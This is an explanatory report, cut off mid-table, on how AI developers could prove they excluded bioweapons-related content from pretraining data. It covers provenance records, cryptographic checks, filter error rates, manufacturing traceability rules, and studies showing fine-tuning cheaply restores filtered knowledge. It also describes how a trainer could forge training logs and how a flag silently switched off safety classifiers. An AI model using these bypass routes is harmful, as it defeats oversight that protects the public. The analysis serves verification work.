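# Verifiable provenance records for AI pretraining data, and what they can prove about excluded hazardous content

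## What an exclusion claim says and what proving it would take

AI developers sometimes make exclusion claims, which are statements that they kept dangerous material, such as protocols for producing biological weapons, out of a model's training data. They exclude this material on the theory that a model trained without it will be less useful to someone who wants to do harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this benefit can survive later attempts to train the knowledge back in. Outsiders can almost never inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have had to take exclusion claims on trust.

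Proving an exclusion claim to someone who doubts it involves two parties: a trainer, who builds the model and makes the claim, and a verifier, who checks it. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, a rival government or the public. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explains why the trainer's own account is not enough. A trainer can falsify whatever it reports about itself, and as more organisations learn to build large models, verifiers have to trust more trainers they don't know.

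### How a model comes out of its data

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Pretraining is the first stage of setting the weights and uses most of the data. In later stages, called post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

The corpus is the full collection of documents that the trainer uses for pretraining. For the OpenAI models discussed below, it contains trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, crawls the web, licenses data, collects it from its own products and human annotators, and has models write new text. For biological models the corpus consists of DNA or protein sequences, but the procedure is much the same. A provenance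 record is a log of where each part of a corpus came from, what the trainer did to it and what the trainer removed.

Training proceeds in steps. In one step the program takes a small batch of the corpus, has the model predict each next token, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

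Here $W_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the shift. The weights after a step depend on the weights before it and on the batch, so the finished model depends on the whole ordered sequence of batches. The finished weights don't record which documents changed them, so nobody can read the training corpus from the model.

Trainers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, mainly so that they can resume the run after a crash. Verifiers can also use checkpoints to divide one enormous computation into segments short enough to rerun.

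### Tools for proving things about hidden data

The simplest proof would be to publish the corpus. Few commercial trainers will, because the corpus is a trade secret and may contain licensed or private text. Publishing the removed part would be worse, since a list of everything a bioweapons filter caught would direct the people it is meant to hinder to useful material. A practical proof therefore has to work on data that the verifier, or at least the public, never sees.

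A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Designers aim to ensure that nobody can find two different files with the same string. If a trainer publishes a corpus's hash and later swaps in a cleaner corpus, anyone with the new file can detect the mismatch. The published hash is called a commitment because it fixes the data while keeping it hidden. However, a trainer can commit to a false corpus as easily as to a true one. Hashes also don't capture meaning, so a dangerous protocol and a close paraphrase of it have unrelated hashes.

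A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the usual toy example, a colour-blind verifier has a red ball and a green ball and suspects that they are identical. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the prover has to say whether they were swapped. A prover who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers have extended the principle to computations, and for a corpus the statement might be "every document behind this published hash scored below the cut-off on this classifier". However, Choi and colleagues judged in 2023 that cryptographic proof of a whole training run was impractically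 slow.

Attested hardware relies on a trusted chip instead of the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the processor runs a program, it hashes the program and can also hash the inputs and the result. It then signs a short statement that this program ran on these inputs, and the verifier checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key can sign any statement.

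### What developers have claimed so far

None of these tools supports the exclusion claims that developers have published. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states in one sentence that OpenAI screened the pretraining data for harmful material, above all "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For this it used the same filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material as for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card doesn't state how much text the filters removed or explain how they work. OpenAI's researchers repeated the claim in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) and added that they had downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, which left roughly half of that material in the training data.

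The evidence that OpenAI did offer concerned the finished model. Its researchers acted as attackers, training gpt-oss further to bring out dangerous biological skills and measuring how far they got. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine, and concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Those six included extra checks on a test about laboratory protocols and further training on data that more closely resembled the test. Few models get this kind of outside scrutiny, but it examined what the model can do rather than what its training data contained. A model could score poorly on a biology test even if its corpus contained plenty of hazardous text, because it might have absorbed that text badly.

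In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) "experimented with removing harmful information" about CBRN weapons. They scored every document in a pretraining dataset with a classifier, dropped those above a cut-off, and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same amount of unfiltered data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The pairing isolates the filter's effect, which makes this better evidence than OpenAI's. But Chen and colleagues do not say that any released Claude model was trained on data filtered this way, so their post makes no exclusion claim about one.

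Developers of biological models have made more specific claims. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model from the research organisation Arc Institute, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi. The Arc Institute has also put the training dataset online, where anyone can search it for sequences that should have been excluded. This makes much of the claim checkable, but the dataset shows only what the developers say they used. The research group Epoch AI reports that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, also excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data of its open-weights version.

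Most biological models come with no such claim. Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 of them, nearly all released since September 2024, and found a documented safeguard of any kind for 3.2%. More than half of those with safeguards are large general-purpose language models. Among the other models in the database, 1.4% have a safeguard, and about a third of those, or roughly six models, filter their training data. The true number may be a little higher, because Epoch AI used a language model to read most of the papers and checked by hand the safeguards it reported, which would not catch every safeguard it missed. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards work.

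Exclusion claims matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the *Deep Ignorance* results, study researcher Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute called filtering "a powerful tool in helping developers balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". If he is right, a developer that wants to release its weights has a motive to overstate how well it filtered.

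### Five statements in one sentence

"We filtered out hazardous content" sounds like a single assertion. A verifier has to take it apart into five, each of which can be false:

1. The trainer defined the hazard adequately.
2. The filter removed the content that fits the definition.
3. The record of the remaining corpus is true.
4. The trainer trained the model on that corpus.
5. The trainer trained the model on nothing else.

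Cryptography can't settle what counts as hazardous content. Chen and colleagues point out that general scientific knowledge serves malicious and legitimate users alike, so any line through it is a judgement. They draw theirs using a classifier, trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and a cut-off score, which was 0.939 in the result above. Changing the cut-off changes what an exclusion claim means, even if the wording stays the same. Evo 2's definition is clearer, because a virologist can usually say what a virus infects, but it is also narrow and leaves out disease-causing bacteria. By technical means, a trainer can hope to prove at most something like "no document in this corpus scored above 0.939 on this classifier". The public will probably understand that as "this model never saw bioweapons information", and biologists have to debate how much the two claims differ.

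A filter's error rates, which are never zero, measure how well it removed what it should have. The record can also be false even if the filter performed well. A trainer might log a collection of scanned papers as filtered when the papers had bypassed the filter, or attribute documents to a harmless source when they came from somewhere else.

Choi and colleagues define what a protocol must do to verify which data a model was trained on. A trainer obtains weights $W^*$ by training on data $D^*$, then reports data $D$ to a verifier. Under a valid protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability when the report is true and rejects with high probability when $D \neq D^*$, whatever feasible computation the trainer used to forge the report. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods are heuristic tests and do not yet amount to such a protocol. Documents alone do not meet this standard.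 A trainer could submit a corpus free of hazardous content and a log in which the run begins at $W_0 = W^*$, the finished model, and the verifier would have no grounds to object unless the rules restrict where a run may begin.

The last statement, that nothing else went in, makes exclusion harder to prove than inclusion. A trainer who wants to show that a model learned from a certain textbook can point to traces of it. To show that the model did not learn from a bioweapons protocol, the trainer has to rule out all undeclared data, meaning data that influenced the model but is missing from the record. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than repeating the entire training run is almost certain to miss a false report that differs from the truth in only a few data points. They aim to catch reports that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. That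 may be enough for a verifier who wants to know roughly how much data went into a model, but hazardous documents could matter even if they make up a very small part of the corpus.

Undeclared data can also get in without deception. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database (253 of 1,196) were built on another developer's model, 58 of them on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Such a developer can keep a complete and truthful record of its own data and still know little about what the base model was trained on. Training on text generated by another model raises a similar problem, because the developer may know little about that model's training data.

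### Mistake, carelessness and deception

A false exclusion claim may come from an honest mistake, carelessness or a lie, and a record that exposes one of these can fail to expose another.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. As Anthropic describes them, these classifiers act on requests that people send to a finished model. They do not filter training data, so the episode is no evidence about what any Claude model's corpus contained. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the report, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched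 off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic, in Anthropic's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic later ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the human users had written in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which testers were trying to provoke harmful answers.

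A data pipeline could have that same flag. If someone marks a batch of documents as coming from a trusted source, the filter skips the batch and the log doesn't record the skip. Everyone at the company would then make the exclusion claim in good faith. A log that lists only the removed documents would not expose the error, because it looks the same whether the filter examined a batch and found nothing or never ran on it. The record needs an entry for every document, with the filter version and the score, so that a missing entry shows that a document was skipped.

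In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other mistakes like this one, and complains that such mistakes last so long and reach such a scale. Eleven months is arguably long enough that an honest mistake becomes carelessness, the failure to check something that would have been easy to check. OpenAI's reuse of its old GPT-4o filters was reasonable if somebody tested them on the new corpus and careless otherwise, but a reader of the model card cannot find out whether anybody did. To settle this, a provenance record would have to include the filter's test results, and someone outside the company would have to repeat the tests on a sample. An entry for every document would not be enough, because the filter would have scored them all, perhaps badly.

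Complete logs and good test results do little to rule out a lie, because a dishonest trainer can produce both. The verifier needs evidence that the trainer could not have fabricated afterwards, such as commitments published before the training run began, and a way to connect it to the model's weights. Choi and colleagues assume that a trainer will lie only if it expects, with high probability, to avoid detection. On that assumption, a check only has to catch lies often enough to deter them. The assumption seems fair for a company with customers and a reputation to lose. It is weaker for a government that wants a militarily useful model and would suffer little if caught.

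## What filters remove, what they miss and what exclusion achieves

Developers who claim to have filtered their data rarely describe the filter. O'Brien and colleagues observed that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result. Their own project, *Deep Ignorance*, gives those details for its own filter. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published their code and models but not the documents that the filter removed.

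### A filter in two stages

The pretraining corpus held 409,935,485 English-language web documents, or about 500 billion tokens. A shorter second phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and question-and-answer text. The first stage of the filter is a word search, because it takes very little compute even over hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues built the word list from 15,231 research papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark, had selected. The benchmark tests "proxy" knowledge, which is close to what a weapons-maker would need but harmless enough to publish. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extracted technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, then checked that each term indicated biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled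 biology papers were in the selected papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set, and 91.58% of the corpus passed this way.

The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It splits long documents into chunks, scores each chunk between 0 and 1, and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so even a chunk with a very low score can get a document rejected. When they raised it to 0.5, the share of annealing documents removed fell from about 5% to 2%.

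The strictest version of the filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million documents. The version that used the most compute ran both stages on every document and added only 0.83% to the training compute, including building the classifier. A verifier with access to the corpus could therefore rerun a filter like this with a very small fraction of the compute used to train the model.

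### Recall, false positives and a worked example

Two rates describe how well a filter sorts documents:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless documents removed}}{\text{all harmless documents}}$$

Suppose that a corpus holds 400 million documents, about as many as the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, and that 10,000 of them are hazardous. (The second number is invented for the arithmetic.) A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds excellent, gives this result:

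| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 399,990,000 |
| Removed | 9,900 | 3,999,900 |
| Left in | 100 | 395,990,100 |

The filter misses 100 hazardous documents and discards about 4 million harmless ones. Only about one in 405 of the discarded documents is hazardous, so a verifier who learns that a trainer removed four million documents learns almost nothing about the 10,000 hazardous ones. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 100 missed documents but also discard more harmless text, much of it probably good biology.

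The trainer can't easily measure recall. In this corpus one document in 40,000 is hazardous, so someone reading a random sample would have to read tens of thousands of web pages to find one. Researchers therefore measure recall on a separate set of documents whose labels they know. On such sets the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught about 98% of the hazardous documents. But over a third of the documents in the broader of the two test sets were hazardous, and those were mostly scientific papers, rewritten versions of the papers, and web pages that Llama had labelled. The same recall may not hold for forum posts or lecture notes.

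Anthropic's experiment gives a reason to doubt that a verifier can pick the best filter from test scores alone. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a model write harmful and harmless ones, and they tested six kinds of classifier on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. A much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check what the small model flagged. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better, rather than worse, on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because real web documents differ too much from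 the synthetic ones, and they used the small model alone for their main result.

It is harder to say how much the missed documents matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by deliberately corrupting a filter's decisions, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small increase in the error rate made a nearly accurate filter much less effective, while further errors in an already poor filter did less additional damage. A trainer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by setting a very strict threshold, though this somewhat weakens the model's other skills. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters (weights), was far too small to test this.

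### Why "hazardous" resists definition

All these rates assume that somebody has already decided which documents are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not address this problem and use the benchmark as their target. That choice affects the word list, a random sample of which includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. The strictest filter could remove a public-health article on vaccines for using two such words. Its writers would reasonably call that a false positive, while someone worried about pandemics might accept the loss.

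Much of the relevant literature is dual-use, meaning that the same paper helps both people who develop treatments and people who want to cause disease. Removing all of it would take a good deal of biology out of the training data, but a trainer who keeps it can hardly claim that nothing dangerous remains.

Hazardous knowledge can also be spread across several documents. One paper reports a finding about a pathogen, another gives a standard laboratory method, and a textbook explains the biology that connects them. A filter that judges each document separately will pass all three, correctly by its own standard, and the model may still combine them. A model can even learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 trained on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and that users could still get basic French out of it.

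A list of English technical terms will also probably miss a protocol written in another language or paraphrased in everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prepare their classifier for paraphrases by having a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Their web corpus was in English, so they did not need to handle other languages, but most commercial developers would. Synthetic text from another model can also introduce the same knowledge in words that no list includes.

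One way around the definitional problem is to classify text by how much it improves a model at the dangerous task, whatever the text is about. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates this for each token. Its developers fine-tuned (further trained) a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly biothreat proxy text. Removing the tokens that the software rated most helpful raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. The scores are clearly informative, but they depend on a particular model and test, so a trainer who defined hazard this way would still have to persuade the verifier that the test measured the right thing.

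### What filtered language models lose

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and compared their scores on WMDP-Bio. A model can answer some of this test's questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question. After O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the strictest filter scored 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version, in which the model never sees the alternatives side by side, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. Its average on general tests was 55.5%, only half a percentage point below the unfiltered model's.

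In the multiple-choice version, the filter removed about two-fifths of the model's margin over chance. Anthropic's filter removed a third, on a different set of questions and at an undisclosed model size. So the two experiments agree better than their headlines suggest, and neither filter brought multiple-choice performance down to chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining margin comes from skill at guessing answers. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge at their chosen threshold. More aggressive thresholds mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed material.

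Rathi and Radford got a larger effect by filtering single tokens. Their classifier marks the medical words in a document, and the trainer excludes those words from the training signal and may also replace them with a blank, but keeps the rest of the document. With the medical words blanked out, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also did less harm to performance on biology for the same loss of performance on medicine, and the effect grew with model size. However, it would complicate a provenance record, because the record would have to include what the trainer blanked out inside each document as well as which documents it dropped.

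No kind of filtering stops a model from using text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the abstract with each question. They point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it. Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the supplied abstracts, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

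### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat proxy text and reported more than ten times the resistance of the alternatives. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit-breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

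Even a tenfold increase in the work an attack requires can leave the total small. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full attack of this kind would take about ten hours on one high-end processor and cost around $50, provided that the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

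*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later experiment, makes the resistance look even weaker. It again used medicine as the stand-in and removed the fifth of its corpus with the most medical content. It then measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A one-billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens, perhaps a few dozen articles. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. The paper's own method, which also trains the model at regular intervals during pretraining to do badly on some of the removed documents, raised it to 2.09 million.

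### Protein and genome models

Filtering is the usual safeguard for biological models too, and defining what to remove is easier here because public databases record which virus a protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms.

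Filtering selectively weakened the models' performance on viral proteins. One test scores a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein by how well their ranking agrees with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins practically unchanged. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models improved at viral tasks faster than filtered ones did.

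Results for individual virus families varied widely around that average. Nearly all the clear damage was to performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the score dropped by only 0.018. Maiwald and colleagues note that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so those scores had the most room to fall. A developer could truthfully claim to have excluded influenza data when training a model like this, but the exclusion might have made almost no difference to what the model can do with influenza.

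Fine-tuning on the excluded families then restored the lost performance. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. After some further training on laboratory data, the restored model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins it had not seen. The paper acknowledges that each model was trained only once, that ESM-2 is a relatively weak model for viruses, and that no accepted method converts these scores into a risk of harm.

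Work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, supports the same conclusion. GovAI describes an experiment in which fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses partly restored the capabilities of concern. Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so nobody knows how much capability the filter removed or what share of it fine-tuning restored.

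*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, presents BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well such models handle viral sequences, the effects of mutations and virulence. Fine-tuning quickly recovered some of the excluded knowledge. More worryingly, some of it seemed to be in the model already, because a linear probe, a very simple predictor that reads a model's internal activity, could extract useful information about viruses without any retraining. Presumably the biology of the permitted and excluded organisms overlaps enough that the model learned something about both from the permitted data.

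### Why the results seem to conflict

Read quickly, this research suggests that exclusion is durable in language models and flimsy in biological ones. The figures don't really support that:

| Study | Model | How the researchers measured recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
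| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens, $47 to $79 |

The protein model took the most tokens to restore of the three, although protein and English tokens are not really comparable. Restoring it cost about as much as restoring the large language model. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared filtering with, and both findings are right. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering far stronger than other safeguards, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found it cheap to undo relative to an attacker's budget.

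The gap between the two language-model results probably has more to do with what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which might take only a few articles, but to answer questions about specific facts it has to learn those facts. If so, the larger figure is the better guide to dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the probability their models gave to correct answers to medical questions during fine-tuning, but they based their figure of 100,000 tokens only on how well the models predicted papers. The effect of model size is also unsettled. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite.

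The two fields do differ in their supply of data. Viral sequences are mostly public, in a standard format and already labelled by species, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good fine-tuning data may become the main obstacle. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, and dangerous text would be harder to assemble than these harmless proxies. However, they fine-tuned on the whole collection, and nobody knows how much worse a cheap, sloppy dataset would do.

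### What a true exclusion claim would be worth

For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a true claim that hazardous content was excluded provides a fair amount of assurance. Users can't freely retrain the model, and if they bypass its refusals, they can extract little about a subject it never learned. They can still supply the missing documents themselves, so the developer also needs other safeguards.

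For an open-weight model, a verifier can conclude from the claim that misuse requires an extra step to undo the exclusion. That step costs under $100 in computing at the sizes that researchers have tested, and it also requires the data and the skill to use it. GovAI says filtering slows or deters adversaries, and notes that undoing it has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents can now supply some of that skill. For viral sequences, then, exclusion gives little protection unless somebody also restricts access to the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues find some encouragement in the fact that their models needed data from a viral family to get good at predicting its proteins and did not pick up the ability from other families. Requiring an extra step is still a much weaker assurance than some developers have drawn from filtering. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining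 data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

A model whose developer can truthfully claim exclusion is also not always the safer one. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model was trained to get worse at the documents that the filter removed, so its developer could not truthfully say that those documents played no part in training. Yet it was about 20 times harder to restore than a model whose developer could truthfully say so.

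The fine-tuning results also suggest roughly how much undeclared data would matter to a verifier. The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack are about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the proportion is nearer one in 200,000. A dishonest trainer could filter the whole corpus properly, log every document, and then add the hazardous material back in a short final run left out of the record. To rule this out, a verifier would have to detect discrepancies of roughly these proportions.

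## Recording where data came from, with lessons from manufacturing

A verifier can find a discrepancy of one part in 200,000 only if the trainer kept a record detailed enough to show it. AI developers have not agreed on a standard form for such records. Food and medicine makers adopted standard records long ago, and some of those records support the same kind of claim, that a product does not contain something.

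### How a manufacturer shows that something is absent

In the United States, a food labelled "gluten-free" must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set this limit in 2013, partly because laboratories could measure gluten reliably down to that level. The rule also bars ordinary wheat flour as an ingredient, so a manufacturer can't dilute the flour until the product passes. The label therefore means that the food was made without certain ingredients and that its gluten content is below a limit tests can reliably measure, not that it contains no gluten at all.

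US drug rules in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) take a similar approach to penicillin, which can cause severe allergic reactions. Manufacturers must make penicillin in separate facilities with separate air handling. If there is a reasonable possibility that it has contaminated another drug, the manufacturer must test that drug by a named procedure and may not sell it if the test detects any penicillin, so the limit is the smallest amount the test can detect.

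Fermentation breaks gluten into fragments that the usual tests can't measure properly, so since 2020 the FDA has required makers of gluten-free yoghurt or sauerkraut to keep records showing that the food was gluten-free before fermentation. Similarly, nobody can recover the training documents from a model's weights, so a claim that hazardous content was excluded has to depend mostly on records from before training.

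ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), an international standard for tracking materials through supply chains, distinguishes a product's characteristics from those of its production. Its examples of production characteristics include the absence of child labour. Testing a shirt normally can't show whether children helped make it, so a buyer who cares has to rely on records and inspections. An exclusion claim is also about production, though the public may well take it as a claim about the product.

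An exclusion claim with a limit and a test might read "fewer than one hazardous document per million, according to version 3 of this classifier, which catches 98% of a published test set". The limit needs to be chosen carefully. The invented corpus in the previous section had 10,000 hazardous documents among 400 million, or 25 per million, before any filtering. It would have only narrowly failed a limit of 20 per million copied from the gluten rule.

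### A batch record for data

The drug rules require a master record, which is the approved recipe, and a batch record, which documents how workers carried it out on one occasion. The section on batch records was last amended in 2008 and was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Batch production and control records*.

The manufacturer gives each incoming lot of an ingredient a code and marks it as quarantined, approved or rejected. Nobody may use a lot until the quality control unit has released it, and rejected lots stay quarantined to keep them out of production. For a trainer, a lot could be one month of a web crawl, a licensed archive or a delivery from a contractor. Its entry would give the supplier, the date, the number of documents and a hash, and the trainer's systems would block training on any lot that had not been released.

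The batch record lists the dates, the machines, the lots and weights of every ingredient, the test results, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. Workers must document each step as they perform it, and record and justify any departure from the written procedure. In a data pipeline, the steps include extracting text from web pages, deleting duplicates, filtering and mixing. Instead of machines, the record would list the exact version of the code and, for the filter, the classifier and its threshold. Under the same rule on departures, an engineer who let a trusted source skip the hazard filter would have to record the exception and the reason for it.

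Manufacturers also have to establish the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of their test methods. Sensitivity is another word for recall, so a trainer who followed this rule would have to measure and record how much hazardous material their filter misses.

Before a batch goes on sale, the quality control unit reviews its records and can reject it. Any unexplained discrepancy requires an investigation, which must extend to other batches that may share the fault. A trainer could give the same power to a named person outside the team building the model. If that person learned that a filter had failed on one lot, the trainer would have to recheck every other lot that went through that version of the filter, including lots already used in released models.

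Retention rules are harder to carry over from manufacturing to AI. Drug manufacturers keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, along with reserve samples of at least twice the amount needed for nearly all the required tests. Model weights don't expire, and people may run copies of an open-weight model long after its developer stops supporting it, so a retention period tied to the life of the product has no natural end. Keeping the corpus costs little compared with training. The removed documents are harder to handle because an auditor needs them to judge the filter, but a thief could misuse them. A trainer could keep their hashes in the ordinary record and store the text under much tighter security.

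### Following a lot from farm to restaurant

A batch record covers one factory, but food passes through many firms. For years, US law required most of them to record only where a product had come from and where it went next. Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) describes these "one step forward and one step back" records, which farms and restaurants did not have to keep. Investigators had to trace a product back one firm at a time.

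FDA's 2022 *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* would change this for some high-risk foods, including soft cheeses, eggs and fresh-cut produce. The firm that first packs a crop gives it a lot code, and every later firm that ships or receives it must record the same code. Only a firm that transforms the food, for example by mixing or repacking it, assigns a new one. Firms must be able to hand over their records within 24 hours.

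Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation. In the summer of 2026, more than 20,000 people fell ill with the parasite Cyclospora in an outbreak linked to lettuce at Taco Bell restaurants. Marler, a lawyer who represents many of the victims, thinks tracing the lettuce took weeks probably largely because the packer's lot codes weren't linked to the restaurants' records.

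No one has had to follow the rule yet. FDA (2025) proposed moving the compliance date from January 2026 to July 2028, and Congress then barred enforcement before July 2028. Congress also told the agency to look for more flexibility in lot-level tracking, and Marler fears this flexibility will severely weaken the rule. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that FDA plans to exempt some restaurants and other small businesses.

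Tracing is easier for a trainer in one respect, because a single company may run nearly all of a data pipeline, whereas FDA expected its rule to cover more than 323,000 businesses. But documents change form more often than foods such as lettuce do. Extracting the text from a web page produces a file with a different hash. Deduplication collapses many copies into one, and the final stage usually joins several documents into one fixed-length sequence. Each of these steps is a transformation, and the record has to link the new identifier to all the old ones. Otherwise, a trainer who discovers that a supplier's archive contained hazardous papers cannot tell which training batches received them.

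### How much mixing a claim can survive

Supply chains differ in how strictly they keep certified and ordinary material apart. The table lists the five models ISO defines, from strictest to loosest, with an invented data equivalent for each.

| ISO model | What happens to the material | Similar claim about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | It comes from one source and stays separate | Every document came from this named archive |
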